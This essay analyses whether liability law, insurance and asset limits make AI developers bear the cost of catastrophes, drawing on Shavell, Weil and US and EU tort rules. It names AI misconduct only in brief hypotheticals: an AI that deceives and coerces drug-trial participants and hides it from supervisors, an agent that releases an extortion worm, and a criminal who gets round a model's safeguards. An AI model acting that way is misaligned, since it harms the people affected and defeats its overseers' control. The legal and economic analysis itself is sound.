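# Do AI developers bear the cost of the catastrophes they risk? Liability, insurance and shared fate

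## What it means for a harm to be priced into a developer's decisions

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems. Many researchers, and some of the people who run these companies, think these systems carry a small chance of enormous harm. A terrorist might use one to make a weapon, for example, or a system might escape human control. Lawyers and economists have long studied dangerous activities, from driving to blasting with explosives, and they ask whether whoever creates the danger also bears its cost. If so, self-interest pushes that person or company toward safety; otherwise, safety depends on conscience or rules.

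Suppose a developer estimates that its finished model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has written widely on AI and liability, told Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that he would want such a company to wait, perhaps six months, until researchers had better tools for inspecting the model. Waiting would cost the company six months of sales. It may also lose market share to less cautious competitors, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. About eight billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. The company would therefore bear the cost of waiting, while almost all of the safety benefit would go to people with no connection to it.

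In September 2026 the same question became a public dispute. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman supported a voluntary slowdown. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes the reply from David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, that the companies should "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". Sacks's position is sound only if liability law makes developers pay for the harm they risk.

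Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it. Decision-makers internalize a cost when they bear it themselves and so take it into account. The idea goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who used factory smoke as an example in 1920. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI, because companies keep the gains from building frontier models, while the risk is spread over everyone else and future generations, and companies leave it out of their decisions about release and scaling. Other people bear part of the cost even if no disaster happens, because they spend money guarding against one.

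The problem is milder when the harm falls on paying customers. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explains in a dictionary entry (Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*) that customers who know a product's dangers will pay less for it, which gives the maker a reason to improve it even without a court. Bystanders can't apply that pressure because they aren't buying the product, but they can sometimes bargain with the maker instead. The neighbours of a noisy bakery might settle for free bread, as in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist, but nobody can make that kind of deal on behalf of the whole world.

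### The standard model of care

The usual economic model of accidents is short, and Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets it out in a page. A company spends x on care, where x includes the money value of effort, so one can count the sales it loses by waiting. An accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x). More care makes the accident less likely, but each further dollar buys a smaller reduction than the one before. The total cost to society is

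x + p(x)h

and the best level of care, x*, is the one that makes this sum as small as possible. At x* the last dollar of care saves exactly one dollar of expected harm.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million, which a large developer can pay. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer could have chosen among three amounts of testing before releasing the system.

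| Testing, x | Chance of the harm, p(x) | Expected harm, p(x)h | Total cost, x + p(x)h |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $200,000 | 4% | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| $400,000 | 3% | $300,000 | $700,000 |

A developer that never pays for the harm considers only the first column, so it does no testing. If it must pay the $10 million when the harm happens, it faces the same costs as society, shown in the last column, and chooses $200,000 of testing because that is cheapest. No regulator has to tell it how much to test. The harm still has a 4 percent chance of happening, but cutting that to 3 percent would cost another $200,000 and save only $100,000 in expected harm.

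Two legal rules can produce this result. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Under negligence, the more common rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court sets reasonable care at $200,000 of testing, a developer that does the testing owes nothing for any harm that follows, while one that skips it would pay $1 million on average, so the developer does the testing. Shavell credits the economist Brown with proving in 1973 that both rules lead to the level of care x*.

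The two rules can lead to different decisions about whether to release the system at all. After $200,000 of testing, $400,000 of expected harm remains, which falls on the developer under strict liability and on the trial participants under negligence. Suppose the release is worth $500,000 to the developer and nothing to anyone else. Its full cost is $600,000, so it is a net loss to society, and a strictly liable developer would not release the system. A developer under the negligence rule counts only the $200,000 and releases it. Shavell shows that, in general, negligence produces the right amount of care but too much of the activity, and that the excess matters more when care leaves more expected harm in place. With advanced AI, this excess could well be the bigger part of the problem, since the best precaution against a catastrophe may be not to release a model yet.

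Insurance replaces an uncertain award with a regular premium, and it can preserve the developer's incentive to take care. If the insurer can observe how careful the developer is, a fair premium equals p(x)h, and the developer again wants to minimize x + p(x)h. If the insurer can't observe this, a fully covered developer has little reason to take care, a problem economists call moral hazard. According to Shavell, the policy then usually covers only part of the loss.

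### Misuse, misalignment and the survival of the courts

The drug trial is a case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and users did not intend. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, such as when a terrorist group builds a bioweapon with a model's advice. Bengio and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between malicious use and malfunctions, but their "malfunctions" include ordinary unreliability as well as loss of control.

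Misuse differs from misalignment, as far as who pays is concerned, mainly because it puts a second culprit, such as a terrorist, between the developer and the victims. The developer can blame the terrorist, but terrorists do not compensate anyone on this scale, so if the developer doesn't pay, the victims mostly go without. In a pure case of misalignment, the developer has no such person to blame, and the argument moves to the companies that trained, adapted and deployed the system. Politicians do not always distinguish the two. Several US senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, and Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes their target as misuse. Yet the leading example is cyberattacks by rogue AI agents, which sounds more like misalignment.

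It also matters whether the courts would still function after a catastrophe, and they might or might not, whether the cause was misuse or misalignment. Weil told Filan that some harms are "practically non-compensable", meaning that nobody could bring the lawsuit or collect the judgment. Extinction is the obvious example, but a lesser disaster could also disrupt a country so badly that its legal system stopped working. A disaster that killed a million people might leave courts and plaintiffs in place, but the damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance coverage.

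### How the cost could come back to the developer

Harm can return to a developer through damages, insurance premiums, a fall in the company's value, and danger to its own people.

Developers already pay damages for harms of ordinary size. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to authors and book publishers in the largest copyright settlement in history, according to *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). VandeHei and Allen add that chatbots now face legal claims as products, so developers probably cannot use the immunity that shields social media platforms from claims over users' posts. The companies' own public warnings may also hurt them, because product liability depends largely on whether the maker could foresee the danger. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to press for less candour. That would be perverse, because outsiders learn about many of these risks from the developers.

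Insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI perils seen so far, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). But a company that owes nothing for a harm has no reason to buy liability insurance against it, so premiums matter only if the company could be held liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made this point to a panel whose draft had suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

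Even without a lawsuit, a company can lose value after a disaster if customers leave or investors sell, though shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. The developer's staff are in personal danger only if the disaster is wide enough to reach them. Even then, as Weil remarked to Filan, people do not feel their own death as heavily as the loss of eight billion lives and all future civilization would warrant.

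There is a decent case that damages, at least, should work better for AI than for many other hazards. Economists recommend taxing petrol because nobody can trace a particular flood to one car's exhaust, but a pedestrian hit by a driver knows whom to sue. Weil, who also works on climate law, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that AI harms will mostly resemble the collision. With carbon, one can estimate how much a tonne adds to the danger but can hardly ever link a given loss to a given emitter. With AI, it is hard to tell how much risk one company's decision adds, which would make a tax hard to set, but the harm itself can often be traced to a particular system and the company behind it.

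The developer will often be one of a few rich companies, and it may be the right one to make pay for the harm. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reports that studies of smaller AI harms tend to find that developers are the "least-cost avoiders", the parties able to prevent the harm most cheaply. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise gave developers of general-purpose AI the primary responsibility for dealing with its risks.

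Tracing a harm to its causes will not always be easy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that places forty harmful orders before anyone looks. A vendor's web page, the software that retrieved it, the model that followed it, the person who let the agent buy things and a slow review process all contributed, and a court could not divide the blame without a record of each step. Partly for this reason, Bengio and colleagues think it is uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI.

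Economists have a remedy for imperfect tracing. Shavell explains that if courts hold the company liable in only a fraction q of cases, they can raise the award from h to h/q, which brings the company's expected payment back to h. A developer that escapes liability half the time should therefore pay double when it is held liable. In the drug trial, that would be $20 million, which a large developer could still afford.

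The remedy is useless when the company can't pay even the original sum. Shavell writes that liability works well as an incentive only if those who cause harm have assets worth nearly as much as the harm they might cause. Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that, on plausible assumptions, most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where nobody could enforce a damages award. If he is right, a developer could compensate every victim it was able to and still have reason to take far too much risk.

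## When the harm is larger than the company can pay

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) examines how far a shortage of assets weakens the incentive to take care. If a person with $30,000 causes an accident that does $100,000 of harm, a court can award the full amount, but the victims will collect only $30,000. The person therefore treats the risk as one of a $30,000 accident. Shavell uses the legal term "judgment-proof" for anyone who can't pay the full damages, though some reserve it for people with no assets at all. He notes that an oil spill or a drug with bad side effects could exhaust the assets of even a large enterprise.

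The standard model of care needs only one change. Let w stand for the most the company could pay, meaning its assets plus any insurance. Society still wants to minimize x + p(x)h, but the company minimizes

x + p(x) × min(h, w)

where min(h, w) is the smaller of the harm and the company's ability to pay. Nothing changes while w is at least as large as h. Once the harm exceeds w, its size drops out of the company's sum, and a company that could pay a tenth of the harm gets a tenth of the proper reward for preventing it.

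### A disaster that kills a million people

US policymakers value preventing a death at about $10 million. Economists call this the value of a statistical life, and they infer it from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. At that rate, a disaster that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm.

Suppose a developer's models have a 0.5 percent chance each year of causing such a disaster, and a precaution would cut the chance to 0.1 percent. Expected harm would fall from $50 billion a year to $10 billion, so the precaution is worth $40 billion a year to society. If the developer can lose at most $150 billion, its own expected loss would fall from $750 million a year to $150 million, so the precaution is worth only $600 million a year to the developer. It would buy the precaution for $500 million a year but not for $1 billion, even though the benefit to society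 would be forty times that cost.

These are roughly the finances of a leading developer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the document Anthropic published before selling shares to the public, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand in October 2026. After its first day of trading, in November, the stock market valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. If victims could collect all of that, the precaution would save the developer $7 billion a year. The developer would then pay $5 billion for it but not $10 billion, so even on this generous assumption it would refuse a precaution worth more than its price.

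Besides taking too little care, a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause may go ahead with projects that do more harm than good. Shavell describes an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage, because it can't lose more than it owns. A developer deciding whether to release a model is in a similar position. Suppose the release is worth $5 billion a year to the developer and its customers together, but would still cause $10 billion of expected harm a year after the precaution. Society would be better off without the release, but the developer goes ahead because its expected legal bill is only $150 million.

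The risk of bankruptcy also gives a company some reason to spend more on safety, because victims can't collect money that has already been spent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses this point, which comes from the economist Beard, along with Shavell's reply that the effect fades as accidents become less likely. If a disaster has a 0.5 percent chance of happening, each dollar spent on safety lowers the company's expected payout by half a cent.

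### Why market value is a poor guide

A company's share price reflects the profits investors expect it to make. A developer whose model had just killed a million people would have far fewer customers, and a government might close it down. A bankruptcy court could give the victims shares in the reorganized company, but those shares would be worth only what investors would pay for its remaining prospects after the disaster.

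Much of what makes an AI company valuable is hard to seize and sell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that the assets of the smaller developers are mostly algorithms, brands, know-how and people. California, where many of the staff work, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. More than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave in November 2023 after the board removed Sam Altman, and they might well leave a bankrupt company too.

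Victims would also have to share the company's assets with its creditors. Under US bankruptcy law, as Hansmann and Kraakman explained in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), lenders with a claim on particular assets take their money first, and accident victims split the remainder with the ordinary creditors. For an AI developer, the ordinary creditors could include the suppliers of its computing power. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, about six times its money on hand. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, also contrasts the company's booming business with its growing commitments. Anthropic won't owe all of this at once, and a supplier could resell some of the capacity. But the company is holding its cash in order to spend it, so much less might be left if a disaster happened a few years from now.

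For these reasons, $150 billion is a more realistic guess than $1.75 trillion at what victims could collect, and even that may be too high. Since shareholders would also lose money when the share price fell, the $7 billion is best read as the most the owners would pay to avoid losing the whole company.

### Precautions that make a disaster smaller

The precautions discussed so far make a disaster less likely. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, show that the outcome can be worse when a precaution instead makes the accident less severe. In their example, good navigation equipment lowers the chance of a shipwreck, while lifeboats save many of the people on board if one happens. For an AI developer, testing a model for dangerous abilities before release is like the navigation equipment, while a system for shutting down every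 running copy within minutes is more like the lifeboats.

Suppose such a system would cut the harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion, saving 900,000 lives if the disaster happened. At a 0.5 percent chance per year, that is worth $45 billion a year to society. The developer with $150 billion would lose all of it in either case, so it has no financial reason to spend even one dollar on the system. Weil likewise argues that once a catastrophe has bankrupted a company on paper, further harm doesn't affect its finances.

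Dari Mattiacci and de Geest also work out when a company would buy this kind of protection under strict liability. If p is the chance of the accident, x the cost of the precaution and h the harm that remains after it, the company takes the precaution only if

w ≥ h + x/p

If the chance of disaster is 0.5 percent, a precaution costing $100 million a year has an x/p (cost divided by probability) of $20 billion. A developer with $150 billion would pay for it only if it brought the harm below $130 billion, or about 13,000 deaths. A company therefore does everything it should to limit severity if it can cheaply bring the harm within its means, and nothing otherwise.

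In a strange intermediate case, a shipowner saves money on lifeboats and then overspends on navigation, because a wreck without lifeboats would be so expensive. This happens only if the owner could have paid for the smaller disaster that lifeboats would have left. A developer whose worst case is still $1 trillion after every sensible measure will spend too little on both preventing a catastrophe and limiting its damage.

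Here, negligence gives the developer more reason to take precautions than strict liability does. Under negligence, taking reasonable care frees the developer from its whole expected loss of $750 million a year, while under strict liability care at best reduces that loss. If a court treated the shutdown system as part of reasonable care, the developer would spend up to $750 million a year on it, compared with nothing under strict liability. The most it would spend on the precaution that lowers the probability of harm would rise from $600 million to $750 million.

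Neither sum is close to what the precautions are worth to society. The advantage also depends on a court knowing in advance which precautions to demand, which is difficult when the developers themselves are still working that out. A negligence rule would also still lead to too many releases.

### Limited liability and the reward for gambling

Limited liability, the rule that caps shareholders' losses at the value of their shares, makes it easier for companies to raise money from strangers. It also means a project can be a good investment for shareholders but a loss to society. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that limited liability therefore draws too much money into hazardous industries.

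Suppose the developer with $150 billion to lose can choose between two plans. The cautious plan earns $20 billion for certain. The hasty plan has a 99.5 percent chance of earning $25 billion and a 0.5 percent chance of causing the $10 trillion disaster. For the owners, the hasty plan is worth about $24.1 billion on average, because a 0.5 percent chance of losing $150 billion subtracts only $750 million. An owner who cared only about money would therefore choose it, even though it is worth about minus $25 billion to society.

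The temptation to risk such harm grows as the owners' stake in the company shrinks. Hansmann and Kraakman explain that borrowing makes this worse, because a company financed with secured loans has less left for accident victims. Owners can also limit their liability by closing the company early. In the states Hansmann and Kraakman describe, former shareholders commonly remain liable for a dissolved company's debts for three to five years, and only up to what they received from it. Most imagined AI catastrophes would be sudden, so early closure matters less for them than for slow poisons like asbestos. It could still matter for a model published for anyone to download, because people can go on misusing the model long after its developer is gone.

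Limited liability can also distort the size of a company. Hansmann and Kraakman expect most hazardous firms to stay too small, so that victims have few assets to claim. They make an exception for firms with a small chance of causing a catastrophe whose damage would far exceed the firm's value, such as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India. These firms may grow too large if the danger rises faster than output. It is unclear whether this applies to AI, but developers that expect larger models to be disproportionately dangerous should probably worry that it does.

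The oil industry offers some evidence that companies respond to these incentives. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* describes a study by the economist Judson Boomhower, who compared how large and small oil and gas drillers in Texas reacted to a 2001 law that made them insure against damages beyond their own assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites the study as strong evidence that judgment-proof firms take too little care and that requiring them to carry insurance can improve outcomes.

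### Putting the danger in a separate company

A rich company can deliberately make itself judgment-proof by putting its hazardous work into a subsidiary with few assets or hiring a small contractor to do it. If something goes wrong, victims can take what the small company has, but they can collect from the rich one only if a court looks past the legal separation between them.

The best-known evidence that this happens on a large scale comes from Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*. They studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, and looked at how many small firms entered American industries between 1967 and 1980. They concluded that the wish to escape liability had raised the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20 percent. Hansmann and Kraakman accepted the pattern but noted that the data did not distinguish subsidiaries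 of large companies from independent firms.

Later work gives reason for more doubt. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, Congress and many states greatly increased liability for oil spills. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found that the major oil companies then carried more of their own crude oil in US waters than before, both in absolute terms and as a share of the total, although observers had predicted that they would leave shipping to small operators with rusty vessels. He argues that a contractor with little to lose is careless, and that a court may make the company that hired it pay for the resulting harm. In his numerical example, hiring the contractor stops being worthwhile once the chance that a court would do this reaches 70 percent, or about 57 percent if the possible harm doubles.

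*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of toxic releases under state pollution laws, also found no clear growth in the number of small firms, though small firms may have specialized in the riskier processes. Strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe.

The evidence is better on what companies do once they have legal protection. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) studies the effect of a Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' cleanup costs. Toxic emissions by those subsidiaries rose by 5 to 9 percent, apparently because the firms invested less in pollution control and not because they produced more. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that each additional corporate layer was associated with 39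 percent more toxic emissions, though companies with dirtier businesses may have more layers for other reasons.

Brooks's argument works for oil companies because they could afford to pay for their contractors' spills. A developer facing a $10 trillion bill couldn't pay it, so it has less reason to fear a careless subsidiary. At least one leading developer is already a subsidiary itself. When Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought his AI company xAI in early 2026, it kept xAI as a separate, wholly owned company. A corporate lawyer quoted in The Star's *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026) explained that xAI's existing liabilities need not become SpaceX's. The arrangement is common and also has tax advantages, so it is no sign that anyone was planning for a catastrophe, but if xAI caused one, SpaceX could argue that it isn't liable.

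### Do the giants have too much to lose?

The firms in the classic literature were mostly small, such as taxi companies and waste haulers. Today's leading AI companies are among the richest in history, so the problem of harm larger than a company can pay may not apply to them.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asked whether each developer could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, with net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Many of the start-ups, including Mistral and Cohere, plausibly could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were possible exceptions; Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $60 billion, might have raised new money. Trout rated xAI as safer than the other start-ups, partly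 because Elon Musk was worth $374 billion. Musk could choose to rescue the company, but limited liability means that victims would have no automatic right to his fortune.

The list is already out of date, because Anthropic now has $131 billion on hand and could pay the $20 billion several times over. But the test measures whether a developer can pay for a disaster that insurers could cover, and the worst AI disasters might be hundreds of times larger. The important quantity is the ratio of w to h, the share of the harm that the company has reason to count.

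| Harm | Equivalent deaths | Share counted by a company that can lose $150 billion | Share counted by a company that can lose $1.75 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 2,000 | 100% | 100% |
| $1 trillion | 100,000 | 15% | 100% |
| $10 trillion | 1 million | 1.5% | 17.5% |
| $100 trillion | 10 million | 0.15% | 1.75% |

The objection holds for the first row and for much of what could plausibly go wrong in the next few years. Exxon paid more than $300 million in private settlements, agreed to spend about $2 billion on restoring the environment, and survived. A big developer has every financial reason to avoid an accident of that size. In another of Shavell's examples, though, a utility worth $200 million could do $1 billion of harm, so it could pay for only 20 percent of it. If a developer's model might kill a million people, the developer would be in a slightly worse position than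 that utility with its entire $1.75 trillion market value at stake, and in a much worse one with $150 billion at stake.

Trout has a different reason for thinking that judgment-proofness is not the main problem. His intuition is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. He concludes that other forces, such as the race for market share, matter at least as much. He may well be right about the race, but the thought experiment doesn't show much about judgment-proofness. In the $10 trillion example, putting another $20 billion at risk makes the precaution worth only $80 million more to the developer, so Shavell's model also predicts that hardly anything would change.

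Trout adds that the model leaves out future profits and everything people value besides money. Market value already reflects future profits, so the $1.75 trillion case includes them. Motives other than money could matter more, but courts can't be relied on to create them.

### Extinction

If the courts survive a disaster, the developer still loses w, but if humanity goes extinct, it pays nothing because nobody is left to sue. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, not counting future generations. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is therefore an expected loss of $80 billion, while the developer's expected legal bill for it is zero. More assets or insurance would not change that.

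Trout argues that if the same things could cause both extinction and lesser catastrophes, a developer that guards against the lesser ones will reduce both risks. That seems likely for some measures, such as catching a model that deceives its testers. The argument fails for measures that help only in the worst case. For example, a safeguard might turn an extinction into a disaster that kills a million people and leaves the courts working. It would save nearly everyone alive, but it would also raise the developer's liability from nothing to $150 billion.

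## What courts and statutes would charge a developer for today

A developer can pay in full for $50 million of harm, though it can't pay for most of a $10 trillion harm. Suppose a computer worm does $50 million of harm by shutting down a chain of hospitals, ruining some of their equipment and injuring patients whose treatment stops. In one case, a criminal tricked a model into writing the worm despite its safeguards. In the other, a user asked an AI agent to make money, and the agent wrote and released the worm itself as part of an extortion scheme that nobody wanted. It is far from certain that a US court would order the developer to pay the $50 million in both cases, although the standard model of care assumes that the developer pays.

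The victims would rely on tort law, the rules under which injured people sue for compensation. Judges in each of the fifty states have built up most of these rules case by case. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) surveys the rules and reports little or no case law on the makers of general-purpose models, so much of what follows is a forecast. To win a negligence claim, the victims must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused their injury, and that the law compensates that kind of damage.

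### Duty, and the criminal in between

Duty is usually easy to establish. A company owes reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical injury or property damage, so a hospital that never bought anything from the developer could still sue. But judges sometimes narrow the duty when they worry about the number of possible victims. After the 1977 blackout, New York's highest court held that the electric utility owed no duty to a tenant who fell on dark stairs in his building, because the landlord held the contract for electricity in the common areas. A jury in another case had found the utility grossly negligent, but the court worried about crushing liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that judges may limit awards for large AI disasters on similar grounds. A developer could then avoid paying even the damages it could afford.

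If a criminal uses a developer's AI to do harm, the developer will say that the criminal caused it. Lawyers call a later act like this an intervening cause. Under the modern approach, it relieves the defendant of liability if the defendant could not have foreseen it. If the crime was foreseeable, the defendant can remain liable, because the risk of that crime may be the reason care was required. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front lock in a building with frequent burglaries can foresee another one.

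Courts have disagreed about whether manufacturers can be liable when terrorists misuse their products. Terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 with an explosive made from fertilizer, and the building's owner sued the fertilizer makers for not making their product harder to detonate. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1999, partly because it considered the bombing unforeseeable. But in 2003 a federal judge allowed victims of the September 11 attacks to proceed against Boeing, on the theory that a stronger cockpit door might have kept the hijackers out.

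AI developers look more like Boeing than like the fertilizer makers. They test their models for misuse and install safeguards against it. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the developers' public warnings will also help victims show that the misuse was foreseeable.

Developers may not be liable even for harms they could foresee. Some courts have protected gun makers from claims over foreseeable crimes because they thought such liability would be bad for society or hard to administer. States could differ over AI in the same way. In 2005 Congress also passed a law that shields gun makers and dealers from most suits over crimes committed with their products. Weil sees this law as a political choice that need not carry over to AI. Nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers can block some harmful uses and keep most of the useful ones.

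In the agent's version, there is no criminal to blame. The user asked only for money, and an AI system is not a legal person whose wrongdoing could relieve its developer of liability. Since January 2026, a California statute known as AB 316 has also barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. But courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and a developer would now struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an agent breaking into a computer.

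### Naming the precaution that the developer skipped

Breach is usually easier to prove against a developer whose model helped a criminal. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a system without carefully testing it for misuse or adding reasonably effective safeguards. If competitors' models refuse the request that produced the worm, the victims have good evidence of breach, because courts treat a departure from industry practice as a strong sign of negligence.

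The claim is much weaker if the developer did what other developers do. Weil imagines a company that carries out all the usual training and testing before release. Someone then gets around the safeguards and runs an enormous internet scam. He thinks the company would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

To win a negligence claim, victims of the agent's worm must point to a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury, and nobody has a reliable method for making a capable agent do only what people intend. Keeping the agent off the market would have worked, but Weil argues that courts would probably not consider this. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the driver needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the danger to everyone else on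 the road. This is the practical reason negligence law leads to too many releases.

Weil's distinction may be a little too sharp. In a 1932 case, two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court still held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device. A court could likewise decide that every leading developer gives its agents too much freedom. But cheap radios already existed in 1932, so the ruling would not help someone whose injury could have been prevented only by a technique nobody had discovered.

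Some misalignment cases will be easier for victims to prove, because the developer failed at something engineers already know how to do. In another example from van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers testing a model ask it to create a worm, which escapes through a hole in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. The victims could fault the containment without explaining how to build a better model. Some of the 2026 cases in which models broke into outside companies during tests may be of this kind.

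In 2024 Anthropic asked California to adopt a liability rule close to negligence. In a letter about SB 1047, a bill the governor later vetoed, it proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this materially contributed to the catastrophe. Weil objected that best practice might not be good enough. Anthropic's letter described AI safety as a young field in which scientists are still working out best practices.

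Negligence law can also discourage developers from investigating dangers, because victims could later use the written findings against them. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could require companies to investigate, or count an investigation as evidence of reasonable care. Legislators could also adopt strict liability for certain risks, so that not knowing about a danger would no longer help a developer in court.

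### Causation and damage

A careless developer pays only if the harm would not have happened without its carelessness. The developer can argue that the criminal would have got the same help from another model, perhaps one that anyone can download, or that he could have written the worm himself. The victims would have to show that this was probably false. They may not even know that a model was involved, since someone whose bank password is stolen can't easily tell how the thief got it.

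An agent's actions are often easier to trace, because the companies that run agents usually keep logs. Victims could use these logs to prove that the model caused the harm. But a negligence claim also requires proof that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm, and an expert may find it hard to say whether another month of testing would have revealed the behaviour that caused it.

The law also compensates some losses more readily than others. At a Senate hearing described in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley said a recklessly made AI product might crash a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank so that people can't get their money. Injured patients have an ordinary negligence claim, but the bank's customers might not, because in most states someone who loses only money, with no injury or property damage, usually can't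 recover it from a careless stranger. Election interference and a flood of misinformation are even harder to fit into a claim for damages.

The victims of the worm must overcome all of these obstacles to win, so their chances shrink with each one. Suppose, with invented figures, that they have an 80 percent chance of establishing a duty, then a 40 percent chance of proving breach, and then a 60 percent chance of proving causation. They would win about 19 percent of the time, and the developer would pay an average of $9.6 million for $50 million of harm. Most cases would settle before judgment, but the settlements would reflect these odds. Courts could correct the shortfall by multiplying the award, as Shavell recommends, but ordinary damages cover only the victim's actual loss.

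### Claims that do not depend on carelessness

If the victims in this example did not have to prove breach, they would win 48 percent of the time and the average bill would rise to $24 million. The bill would probably rise further, since they would also no longer have to show that a particular precaution would have prevented the harm.

Product liability law allows injured people, including bystanders, to sue the maker of a defective product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues reported that courts usually did not regard software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida treated Character.AI's chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, in a suit brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself. This early ruling did not bind other courts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

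Product liability is also less strict than it sounds. In many states, someone who claims that a product's design is defective must describe a reasonable alternative, which is again a problem if no fix is known. Some states, including California, also let certain victims argue that a product was less safe than its ordinary users would expect. An agent that turns to extortion when asked to make money would surely fail that test. But California courts reserve the test for dangers that ordinary people can judge without experts, and a developer would argue that AI is too complicated for that. The test helps the criminal's victims less, because few people expect a model's safeguards to stop everyone who tries to defeat them.

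European law will soon favour victims more. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victims show that it is likely. The maker owes the victim just as much if a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

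A maker can still avoid liability under the directive by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect. That defence looks weak for a developer that has published its own tests of agents misbehaving. A bigger gap is that only individuals can claim, so the patients could use the directive but the hospital chain could not. The directive also applies only to products that go on the market after the December date.

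In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which covered fault-based claims. It would have helped victims obtain evidence from companies and let courts presume causation in some cases. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

In the US, full strict liability applies to the "abnormally dangerous" activities on Weil's list, such as blasting and keeping tigers. To decide whether to add an activity, judges consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how common it is. The lack of a reliable fix helps victims here because it means care can't reduce the risk enough, though it hurts them in a negligence case. Weil argues that courts should add the creation of powerful systems that nobody understands. Van der Merwe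 and colleagues find it conceivable that courts would, because only a few companies do it and the risks might be unusually large. But they note that judges rarely extend the list, and usually don't apply the rule to the maker of a dangerous object once it has been sold.

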